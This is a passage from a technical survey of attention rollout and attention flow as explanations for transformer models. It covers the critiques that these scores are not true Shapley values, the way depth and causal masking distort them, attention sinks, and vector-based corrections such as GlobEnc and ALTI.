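Metzger and colleagues challenged the assumption that players in the same layer don't affect one another. In their two-token example from the section on computing flow, the tokens have equal weights of 0.5, and all flow to either one must pass through a single edge with a capacity of 0.5.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
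| One joint flow | anything from 0 to 0.5 | the rest of the 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, with flow recomputed for each coalition | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the first token to join adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. A token's contribution depends on whether the other has already joined, which the 2021 proof rules out.

Keeping the joint flow fixed avoids this problem in the proof, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do this when they say it is calculated only once. But then the scores depend on which joint flow the algorithm happens to return. If it sends all 0.5 to token 1, token 2 becomes a null player, even though the two tokens have identical places in the network. This doesn't strictly violate symmetry, although Metzger and colleagues suspected that it did. The fixed payoff already treats the tokens differently, and it does so unfairly because the choice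 of flow is arbitrary.

This undermines one of the uses that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed. They write that if a token has zero flow in one layer but not in the layer below, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. But a zero may reflect only which maximum flow the algorithm returns. In the two-layer example from the section on computing flow, one maximum joint flow gives token 2 nothing and another gives it 0.42.

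For a single output position, if flow and rollout give any token different scores, the tokens share capacity and the independence assumption is false. Rollout describes a valid joint flow with a total of 1, the most that can leave the output position. If the tokens didn't share capacity, their separate flows would also add up to 1. Since a token's separate flow is never smaller than its rollout score, the totals can match only if the two methods give every token the same score.

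The shape of an attention graph typically prevents its paths from carrying flow independently. *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (Xiao, Zhang and Fang, 2026) shows when all the paths through a network can carry their full capacity at once. Paths that have merged must never branch again, and each shared edge must have enough capacity for all the paths that use it. Such a network has only one maximum flow. In a transformer with three or more layers, a position in a middle layer typically receives flow from many positions above and passes it on to many below, so paths repeatedly merge and branch again.

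### Recomputing the flow for every coalition

Game theorists already study the game in which each coalition gets its own maximum flow. In *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), players own some of a network's edges, or arcs, and anyone can use the rest. A coalition's payoff is the maximum flow through its own edges and the public ones. We can apply this to attention by letting each token own the edge that connects it to the sink and making all the attention edges public.

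In the two-layer example, tokens 1, 2 and 3 can carry a flow of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 on their own. Tokens 1 and 2 together can carry 1, as can tokens 1 and 3, but tokens 2 and 3 can carry only 0.8. All three can carry 1. The table compares the resulting Shapley values with the other scores for the same network.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1 |
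| Separate flows | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| One possible joint flow | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Shapley values, with flow recomputed (rounded) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1 |

Token 2 ranks first in rollout and separate flows, but second in the recomputed Shapley values. It can carry the most alone, but tokens 1 and 3 can carry the full flow without it, so it adds nothing when it joins last, while token 1 adds 0.2. Separate flows measure how much a token could carry if no other token used the capacity, so they don't account for this redundancy.

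Recomputing the flow also removes the computational advantage, because an exact calculation needs a maximum flow for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. A general shortcut is unlikely, since *Power in threshold network flow games* proves that a version of the Shapley value is NP-hard to compute in a closely related game, where a coalition wins if it can carry enough flow. The regular layers of attention graphs might still allow a faster method. Sampling 1,000 random orders would take about 1,000 times as many flow calculations as attention flow.

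### A payoff made of separate flows

Metzger and colleagues repaired the proof by changing the payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token adds its own flow to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value equals that flow. The value of a maximum flow is unique even when several routes achieve it, so the scores no longer depend on which route the algorithm finds.

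Metzger and colleagues say that this payoff "trivially qualifies as a Shapley value", and "trivially" is accurate because the same construction works for rollout scores or random numbers. It also produces payoffs larger than the flow the network can carry. In the two-token example, the payoff of both tokens together is 1, but only 0.5 can reach them together. The efficiency axiom holds, but the total being divided isn't the size of any flow in the network.

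Metzger and colleagues based their case for the method on its usefulness in experiments. Other researchers still cite the original claim that attention flows are themselves Shapley values. For example, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) credits the 2021 paper with showing this.

### Choosing one flow with a log barrier

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht kept the joint flow and tried to make it unique. If a network has two different maximum flows, any weighted average of them is also a maximum flow, so it has infinitely many. In the two-layer example, averaging rollout's scores with the joint flow's scores in the table above gives (0.54, 0.21, 0.25), which also come from a maximum flow.

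To see whether this matters in practice, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built each network in two equivalent ways, one with every edge reversed and the source and sink swapped. Both versions had the same maximum total flow, but the flows on individual edges differed for every combination of token count and layer count they tried. The token scores also differed for every sentence they tested. They concluded that the 2021 method isn't well defined, because a given payoff has only one set of Shapley values.

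Their solution, Generalized Attention Flow, adds a penalty called a log barrier to the maximum-flow problem. For an edge with flow f and capacity u, the penalty is

−μ · [log f + log(u − f)]

where μ is a small positive number. The penalty rises towards infinity as the flow approaches either zero or the edge's capacity, so the solution keeps some distance from both. The sum of the penalties is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has only one lowest point. The problem therefore has only one solution.

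In the two-token example, giving either token all the flow would leave an edge to the other token empty, and an empty edge has an infinite penalty. An even split has the lowest penalty and gives each token about 0.25. The total falls slightly below the true maximum because the barrier doesn't let any edge fill completely. With μ = 0.01, a single edge of capacity 1 would carry about 0.99. A smaller μ brings the result closer to the maximum. With the barrier, both ways of building the network gave the same scores for the example sentence.

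The barrier makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't make them Shapley values of the recomputed game. For the flow from position 1 in the two-layer example, the barrier gives scores of about 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22 as μ approaches zero, while the recomputed Shapley values are 0.43, 0.38 and 0.18. They differ because the barrier divides the flow by how much room the flow leaves on each edge, not by what each token adds to a coalition. Any other strictly convex barrier would also select a single flow, but possibly a different one.

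Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values, but the proof repeats the step from 2021. They compute the flow once and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' shares. The barrier selects a single flow, and each token's share of it is then its Shapley value by definition. The same proof covers the versions of their method that take capacities from gradients. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) later replaced maximum flow with PageRank, which scores tokens by the long-run behaviour of a random walk and has a unique solution without a barrier.

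### What the payoff measures

Each of these proofs relies on an additive payoff, in which a token adds the same amount whichever other tokens are present. There is then no need to average over coalitions, so the calculation takes little computation. But Shapley's method is most useful when contributions depend on one another. In the first example, "truly" adds nothing by itself and 0.12 after "great", which an additive payoff can't represent. Transformers often combine words in this way. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann et al., 2025) introduces a new kind of surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the transformer, because additive surrogates are a poor match for attention.

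The payoff also measures flow in the attention graph rather than the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge a version of this limit. Their result holds only when the payoff is the total flow through a layer, which they describe as "reflective of model confidence but not of the prediction correctness".

Even the link to confidence is doubtful. The maximum joint flow from a single output position, such as CLS, is always exactly 1 because the position's attention weights sum to 1. The total to divide is therefore the same whether a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 51% or 99%. If the flow starts from all the output positions, the total can vary, but it depends only on the attention weights, not on the probabilities the model computes from the final vectors.

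In an experiment by Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment model gave "John is a good killer." a probability of less than 1% of being positive. Adding a smiling emoji raised this to 59%, but attention flow still scored "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little weight. The rise measures the emoji's contribution only when it is added last, so it isn't the emoji's full Shapley value, but it does show that a token with little flow can reverse the prediction. Some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, but averaging over all heads hid this.

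Classifiers raise a further problem, because attention flow gives each token the same score for every class. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proved that when a model has several outputs, the four axioms require a separate calculation for each. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A token with a Shapley value of 0.2 for "positive" must therefore have −0.2 for "negative". Attention flow gives the token a single positive score, which can't be right for both classes. The paper concludes that attention-based scores and Shapley values answer "fundamentally different interpretability questions", one about how a model routes information internally and the other about how much each input contributed to the prediction.

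KernelShap estimates Shapley values for the prediction by masking sets of tokens and running the model. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht timed it on a short sentence, it took about as long as joint attention flow.

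## How depth and causal masking distort the scores

Rollout and flow scores depend on the network's depth and causal masking as well as on what the model attends to. As the number of layers grows, rollout tends to give every output position nearly the same scores. In a decoder, causal masking also makes rollout shift much of the score to the first token, even when the attention weights don't depend on what the tokens are. Flow has a milder form of the same bias.

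### Why deep rollouts give every position the same scores

Each new layer replaces the rows of the rollout matrix with weighted averages of those rows. An average lies between the lowest and highest values, so averaging can't increase the spread between rows. After many layers the rows are usually almost identical, so the scores for the CLS token are almost the same as those for any other position.

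The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the rows are. It is half the largest L1 distance between any two rows, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The coefficient is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens.

The layer 1 matrix in the three-token example has the rows (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The first and last rows differ by 0.6, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the coefficient is half that, 0.6. Matching position 3's scores would require moving 60% of position 1's score to other tokens.

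The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients. If every layer had this same matrix, the coefficient would be at most 0.6⁶, or 0.047, after six layers and 0.6¹², or 0.002, after 12. For this matrix, the actual values equal these limits:

| Layers | Scores for position 1 | Scores for position 2 | Scores for position 3 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
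| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.08 | 0.24, 0.52, 0.24 | 0.08, 0.48, 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.273, 0.500, 0.227 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.227, 0.500, 0.273 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 0.251, 0.500, 0.249 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.249, 0.500, 0.251 | 0.002 |

Once the rows are this similar, later layers can hardly change the scores. Each further layer only averages the rows of the six-layer matrix, so token 1's score stays between 0.227 and 0.273 for every output position, whatever the attention weights in layers 7 to 12. Even if CLS attended mainly to one decisive position in the last layer, its rollout scores would barely change.

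Identical rows can still be uneven. In the table, token 2 gets half of the score. The coefficient is also 0 for a matrix in which every row gives the same token a score of 1.

The rows don't have to converge, either. If every position attended only to itself, the coefficient would stay at 1 at any depth. A softmax always produces positive weights, so each layer brings the rows at least slightly closer together. But Biccari and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee convergence, because the reductions could shrink from layer to layer.

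Rollout assigns half of each row's weight to the residual connection, so the coefficient of a layer with n tokens is provably at least (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is just under a half for long inputs. If attention is completely uniform, the coefficient halves with every layer and equals 2⁻ᴸ after L layers.

### Contraction in models that predict age

Biccari and colleagues measured this contraction in their age-prediction models, which take 72 metabolic and clinical measurements as input. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on data from 12,744 people, three times at each depth, and tested them on 1,594 others. The table compares their coefficients with those the formula gives for uniform attention.

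| Layers | Measured coefficient | Coefficient for uniform attention | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 6.0 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 6.0 |

The models were about equally accurate at every depth, but the differences between the rollout rows almost disappeared. At each depth in the table, the measured coefficient is only 1.4 to 1.6 times the value for attention that ignores its input, so contraction this strong doesn't require learning. The researchers measured it only in trained models, so they could not tell how much training contributed to it.

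Their main theorem shows that the L1 distance between any row and the average of all the rows is at most 2(n − 1)/n times the coefficient, so the rows are nearly the same when the coefficient is small. With 11 layers, the largest distance was 0.0011, so one list of 72 scores described every position almost perfectly. These models average their final vectors to make a prediction, so little is lost if the rows are the same. The loss is more serious for someone who wants to know what a particular position drew on, such as the masked pronoun in Abnar and Zuidema's BERT example.

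Training changed the shared list of scores. In the trained models, its L1 distance from a flat list was between 0.13 and 0.16, so a measurement's score differed from an even share by about 15% on average. In models with random weights, the distance was 0.018. The trained list stayed uneven at every depth, so contraction removed the differences between positions but not those between measurements.

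To test whether these differences were related to the predictions, Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with GradientExplainer, a tool in the SHAP package that uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. In individual runs, the two methods shared two to five of their top six measurements, whereas two random rankings would share half a measurement on average. Over all 72 measurements, however, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth. Rollout may have found some of the influential measurements, but its ranking of the others agreed with GradientExplainer's no better than chance. Rollout's rankings also varied more than GradientExplainer's when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting weights.

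The researchers proved one link between rollout and Shapley values, but only for a nearly linear model with independent inputs and the same rollout matrix for every input. In such a model, a measurement with a small column sum can't have a large average Shapley value, apart from an error term. A large column sum doesn't guarantee a large average Shapley value, though, and real metabolic measurements don't meet the independence assumption.

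This is why Biccari and colleagues warn against treating rollout as a faithful attribution. They write that neither similar rows nor an uneven profile shows that a model has learned anything or that a highly ranked measurement matters to its predictions. They used data from one group of patients and a second dataset that ChatGPT generated, so the near-zero correlation may not hold for text or images. The contraction is a more general concern because it follows from multiplying the matrices.

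### Rank collapse in the model and in rollout

A matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Biccari and colleagues relate their result to a 2021 paper by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas about the model's vectors rather than explanations, which showed that pure attention "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth". In a model with only attention layers, each layer averages the vectors of the layer below and applies the same learned matrix to all of them. If the product of the attention matrices has identical rows, every position ends up with the same vector, so the vectors no longer distinguish one token from another.

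Real transformers counteract this with residual connections and feed-forward sublayers. Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half but leaves out the feed-forward sublayers, so its rows can converge even if the model's vectors remain distinct. There is good evidence that BERT's vectors do remain distinct, since Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original token from a last-layer vector. Nearly identical rollout rows would misrepresent such a model.

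Users can check for this problem by comparing the CLS row with the rows of a few other positions. If the rows match, the heat map describes the input as a whole and gives little information about which tokens contributed to CLS in particular.

### How a causal mask favours the first token

In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself. Its row in the rollout matrix is therefore (1, 0, 0, …) at every depth. If all the rows converge to the same row as depth increases, it must be this one, which gives the first token the entire score.

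Suppose a decoder has three tokens, and each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. After the residual step, the rows of every layer's matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). The attention weights are the same whatever the tokens are, so they carry no information about the content. The last position, which predicts the next token, gets these rollout scores:

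| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Rollout can be described as a random walk over tokens. In a decoder, the walker can stay where it is or move to an earlier token, but never to a later one. Once it reaches token 1 it can't leave, and each layer gives it another chance to get there, so token 1's rollout score grows with depth.

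Longer inputs slow the concentration of scores on the first token but don't prevent it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for the scores under uniform causal attention with a residual connection. With a residual share of one half, 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the first token gets about 30% of the score, around 300 times an even share. A token in the middle gets about 0.004%. The last token gets more, 0.025%, because the residual connection carries some of its content directly to the top layer.

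Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that both rollout and flow would be biased towards the initial tokens in a decoder. All their experiments used encoders without a causal mask. They advised users to normalise for the "receptive field of attention", the set of positions each token can attend to, but gave no formula.

### Attention sinks

Trained decoders often have attention sinks, which bias the scores further. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives a large amount of attention whatever token it holds. One common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so when nothing in the context is relevant to the head, it puts the weight on the first token.

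Even a moderate sink can dominate a rollout. If every position gives 60% of its attention to the first token, the residual step halves this to 30% per layer. The chance that a walker avoids the first token through 12 layers is 0.7¹², or 1.4%, so the first token gets 98.6% of the score, even if its value vectors are close to zero and it adds almost nothing to the output.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects attention sinks to the causal mask. It proves that in a causal model without residual connections, the product of the attention matrices converges exponentially to the first token as depth increases. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay within fixed bounds, so that no softmax weight can shrink towards zero.

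The same analysis covers two other masks. With a sliding window, each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, but the product still converges to the first token of the whole sequence, only more slowly. With a prefix mask, every position can attend to the first K tokens, and those K tokens share the score. In earlier experiments, sinks appeared in the same places, on the first token of the sequence with a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens with a prefix mask. This match suggests that the mask helps determine where sinks form, but it doesn't show that convergence across layers causes them, since a sink is a pattern in the attention weights of individual layers.

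### How much of the bias is in the model

There is some evidence that early tokens really do have more influence on the output, in which case a high score for the first token would be accurate. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only models to find a matching item in a sequence. The correct item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training sequences, yet the models favoured earlier positions, and deeper models did so more strongly.

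Chowdhury measured the influence of each position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, using the size of the output's gradient with respect to each of 2,048 input tokens. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the very end. The ranking of the positions matched the formula with a correlation of 0.99. The trained model kept this U shape but added sharp peaks, which fell at the boundaries between documents when the input joined several together. Chowdhury argues that the architecture itself contributes to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models make poor use of information halfway through a long prompt.

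Real decoders favour early tokens, but they also favour recent ones, and rollout with a residual share of one half can miss the preference for recent tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with measured influence in ten language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They averaged the influence of each position over many prompts of 256 tokens, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between this average and the rollout profile. This distance is how far, on average, the scores would have to move along the input to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the input's length.

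| Residual share in the rollout | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| One half in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

A distance of 0.60 means the average unit of score would have to move about 150 positions. At this length, the usual half share was hardly better than ignoring the residual connection. When the researchers measured influence by blanking out tokens instead of with gradients, the half share did just as badly (0.63), while the measured shares were still close (0.10).

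Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate attention's share from the sizes of three sets of vectors: those that enter the layer, the update that attention adds, and their sum. The formula is

λ = (size of sum + size of update − size of input) / (2 × size of sum)

and it treats the input and the update as two players in a game whose payoff is the size of their sum. The share λ is the update's Shapley value divided by the total payoff. If the sizes are 9 for the input, 2 for the update and 10 for the sum, then λ = (10 + 2 − 9)/20 = 0.15, so attention gets 15% of the layer and the residual connection 85%.

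Applying this share to the three-token decoder changes the rollout scores after 12 layers from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.50, 0.22 and 0.28. The first token still scores highest, but the last now scores higher than the middle one, so the scores form a U shape even in this example.

Under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the researchers also proved that the first token receives the entire score in an infinitely deep model if, and only if, the sum of λ over all the layers is infinite. The sum is infinite when λ is any fixed share, including one half. In a finite model, the result depends on both depth and input length. At 2,048 tokens, the half share was about as accurate as the measured shares for the 30-layer BLOOM model (a distance of 0.15 against 0.14), because 30 layers were too few for the score to reach the start of such a long input. For a 64-layer Qwen2.5 model, the half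 share was much less accurate (0.74 against 0.06).

As a further test, the team weakened or strengthened the attention updates by 20% in six of the models. The rollout with measured shares correctly predicted whether the first and last tokens would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons. However, the real changes were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

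These results are strong evidence against a fixed half share in decoders, but they concern average profiles over positions. For some models, the researchers removed content from the attention weights and kept only the effect of position. A method could match the average profile and still rank the words of a particular prompt badly.

### Flow networks for decoders

Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow from encoders to decoders. In their flow network for decoders, edges run from each token only to the same or later positions because of the causal mask. The flow starts at one token and ends at the last position's final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

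The mask also biases flow when attention is uniform, though much less than it biases rollout. In the three-token decoder with a half residual share, the flow scores after 12 layers are 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67. The first token scores 1.5 times as high as the last, compared with more than 100 times for rollout. Token 3 cannot score above 0.67 because its only path to the output runs through its own position in every layer. Paths from token 1 can pass through all three positions, and more layers add more paths.

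Metzger and colleagues describe the bias differently. They say it favours tokens that the model predicted later, because these have more incoming edges, and they normalise the scores to remove it. Their requirement is that if every edge had the same capacity c, every token should score c. For the flow from token m to the position that predicts token n, in a network with N tokens, they divide by

1 + (N − (n − m)) − m

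However, m cancels out, leaving 1 + N − n. For any one prediction, this divides every token's score by the same number, so it can't change their ranking or remove a bias towards some tokens. With equal capacities and at least two layers, the flow from token m is (n − m) · c, because it can spread over n − m positions. Dividing by n − m would therefore meet the requirement, and the printed formula may contain a mistake.

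Even the corrected divisor wouldn't suit real attention weights, which get smaller as a position has more tokens to attend to. In the uniform example, it would change the scores from 1.00, 0.83 and 0.67 to 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, replacing a bias towards the first token with a stronger bias towards the last.

Metzger and colleagues found a heavy bias towards the first token in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations: the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input was. They suggest that DialoGPT may benefit from this bias because many Reddit conversations consist of very short sentences. But GPT-2 has the same bias and isn't a chat model, so the causal mask and attention sinks are a more likely explanation.

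Changes in flow from one prediction to the next can still be informative. For the prompt "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession" when GPT-2 predicted "doctor". Comparing a token's score between nearby predictions removes much of the bias, because the token's position stays the same and the flow network grows only slightly.

### Models with an encoder and a decoder

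For encoder-decoder models, such as translation models, Metzger and colleagues join the flow networks of the encoder and decoder. They connect the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer and use the decoder's attention weights over those vectors as the edge capacities. Flow from an input word can then pass through the encoder, enter the decoder at any layer and continue to the position that predicts the next word.

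The encoder has no causal mask, so the input tokens should be largely free of the first-token bias. This is supported by one small experiment in which a model had to find values that make the logical formula "b or (a and not a)" true. The part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. The tokens for a received much less flow than b, even when the bracketed part came first.

Metzger and colleagues also analysed a model that translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German with a masculine word for "pilot". The flow for one head connected "pilot lost her" to the German words for "the pilot", while the flow for another connected "pilot" and "suitcase" to their translations. They took this as a hint that the gender bias might come from the first of these heads, but didn't test this by changing or disabling it.

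### Rollout's scores on generative models

Deiseroth and colleagues tested rollout on decoders when evaluating AtMan, their method of weakening one token at a time. Rollout normally explains a single output position, so they added the target text to the end of the prompt and combined the attention from all the target's positions. They measured precision as the percentage of the total score that falls on the correct patches or words, averaged over all examples.

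| Test | Rollout | AtMan | Flat scores (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages: find the named object in a picture | 43.6 | 65.5 | 56 |
| SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 23.1 | 73.7 | 2 |

The last column follows from the size of the correct regions. The objects cover 56% of the picture on average, so a map that scored every patch equally would reach about 56. Rollout did worse than that on pictures. On text, the answers averaged 3.4 tokens in paragraphs of about 153, so scoring every token equally would give a very low result. Rollout did around ten times better than that, but still far worse than AtMan.

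On images, rollout gave very high scores to the last two image patches, just before the prompt text, rather than to the first token. The researchers suspected that the causal mask was responsible. Leaving out the last patch improved the results but left that part of the image unexplained. The position that scores too high can therefore vary between models and types of input, and a correction aimed only at the first token would have missed these patches.

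These numbers may underestimate how well rollout can work in a decoder. They come from the developers of a competing method, who used their own adaptation of rollout and left out the normalisation for position that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended. The numbers still show that rollout can give very poor results when applied to a decoder with little change.

### Correcting for position

The simplest correction, dropping the first token and rescaling the other scores, only moves the bias to the next token. In the three-token decoder with 12 layers, token 2 then gets 86% of the remaining score and token 3 gets 14%, although the attention carries no information about either.

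Another option is to divide each score by the score that uniform attention would produce at the same depth and length. If the rollout scores in this decoder were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and uniform attention gives 0.944, 0.048 and 0.008, the ratios would be about 0.95, 1.9 and 1.3. Token 2 stands out, while token 1 scores slightly lower than its position alone would predict. This follows Abnar and Zuidema's advice in spirit, but the ratios become unreliable for long inputs. With 1,000 tokens and 12 layers, uniform attention gives the second-to-last token a score of only about 0.000003, so a tiny difference in score can produce a huge ratio.

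Researchers have changed the rollout calculation for models that handle both images and text. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) uses rollout to find the parts of a video that match a description. Its version normalises attention according to which tokens are visual and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to those tokens. This suits a task where only the visual tokens matter, but it doesn't correct for token order.

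## What attention weights leave out, and the methods that add it back

Rollout and flow both start from attention weights, so adjusting their scores for position can't add information the weights lack. An attention weight sets how much of a vector a position takes, but it doesn't include the vector's length, its direction or what the rest of the layer does to it. Some newer methods add this information to each layer's matrix and still multiply the matrices together, as rollout does. Others use it to set the capacities of a flow network, or follow the vectors themselves through the model.

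### The length of the vectors

Suppose a position gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. If the first token's value vector has a length of 0.01 and the second's has a length of 2, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and the second 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The second contribution is about 86 times as large, but rollout and flow would favour the first token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring these contributions directly. A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by its part of the layer's output matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first, so the head's output is

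yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

where α is the attention weight and f applies the value and output matrices. The length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) shows how much token j adds to position i in that head.

In BERT, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) within a head averaged 22% of the mean length across all heads. This variation matters most for the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage. Heads often give separators a lot of attention, but the more attention a separator receives, the shorter its f(x) tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect.

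BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's rarity in the training data, while attention weights had almost none (0.06). A method that uses only the weights therefore misses how BERT reduces the influence of words such as "the".

### How strong the residual connection is

Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix in every layer of rollout to represent the residual connection. The problem is that they fix its share at one half instead of measuring it. Some critics mistakenly claim that rollout ignores residual connections altogether, and Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, give this as a reason for its noisy maps on images.

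In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi's team measured how much each layer mixes positions. For each position, they added up the vectors it receives from all other positions, then measured the length of that sum and the length of the vector it keeps from itself. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the total of the two. It averaged 18.8% in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a similar model. Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, which implies a ratio of about 48%, slightly under 50% because some of each position's attention goes to itself. Rollout overstates the average mixing per layer by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

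The error compounds over 12 layers. If 48% of a position's content came from elsewhere in every layer, only 0.04% of its original content would remain after the last one, compared with 8% if the share were 18.8%. Brunner and colleagues found that a position's own token still accounted for 10.7% of the gradient after BERT's last layer. That is much closer to 8%, although gradients and vector lengths measure different things.

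*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use a measured mixing ratio in ordinary rollout. The method removes each position's attention to itself, rescales the remaining weights to add up to the mixing ratio, and gives the rest to the position itself. In the three-token example, position 1 had raw attention (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in layer 2, which rollout turned into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). With a mixing ratio of 20%, the row becomes (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). This change alone improved the scores' agreement with gradients on all three datasets tested. Herasimchyk and colleagues' 2026 version of rollout for decoders, described in the previous section, also replaces the fixed half with measured shares.

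### Normalisation and feed-forward networks

Each layer also applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from every entry, divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned number and adds another learned number. Because the learned multipliers can differ between entries, they can shrink some contributions and enlarge others, depending on which entries each contribution mostly lies in.

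The result of dividing by a standard deviation can be split between tokens, even though the operation isn't linear. Once the model has run, the standard deviation is a known number, so the program can divide each token's contribution by it. The parts still add up to the real output, apart from the learned number added at the end.

The feed-forward network, which rollout leaves out, can also change how much each token's contribution matters. It is harder to split by token because its activation function is nonlinear. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to an entry, the total is 1 and ReLU returns 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Dividing the 1 between the tokens therefore requires an extra rule, and more than one rule is possible.

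### Heads, signs and classes

Rollout's averaging counts all heads equally, but *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reported that a few specialised heads contribute most and that the model still works without many of the others. Vector-based methods avoid this averaging by adding up the vectors that all the heads transfer from position j to position i and measuring the length of the sum. A head that transfers short vectors contributes little to the sum, and two heads that transfer opposite vectors cancel out.

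However, a length is never negative, so it shows how far a token moved the output vector but not whether the move was towards a class or away from it. To show that, a method has to include the step that rollout and flow leave out, in which the classifier converts the CLS vector into a score for each class.

### Measured contributions in place of attention weights

GlobEnc keeps rollout's multiplication but builds a new matrix for each layer:

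1. For each pair of positions, it adds up the weighted and transformed vectors from all heads.
2. It adds the layer's input to each position's contribution to itself, which includes the residual connection at its real strength.
3. It applies both of the layer's normalisations to every contribution.
4. It records the length of each resulting vector in the matrix.

The program then multiplies the matrices without adding an identity matrix. GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because the network is nonlinear, but the network still affects the standard deviation used in the second normalisation. Including only the first normalisation made agreement with gradients much worse than including neither, while including both gave the best results.

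Length can still mislead. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons. Direction matters as well as length, and a few entries in a model's vectors can be so large that they dominate any length computed from squares. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution is to the full output of the attention block. It uses the L1 distance from the previous section. The score is

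cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖₁)

where Tᵢⱼ is the contribution from position j and yᵢ the output. ALTI rescales each row to sum to 1.

For example, suppose three tokens contribute (5, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, 0), which add up to (4, 3).

| Contribution | Length | Share by length | ALTI score before rescaling | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 5.10 | 55% | 7 − 3 = 4 | 57% |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 24% | 7 − 4 = 3 | 43% |
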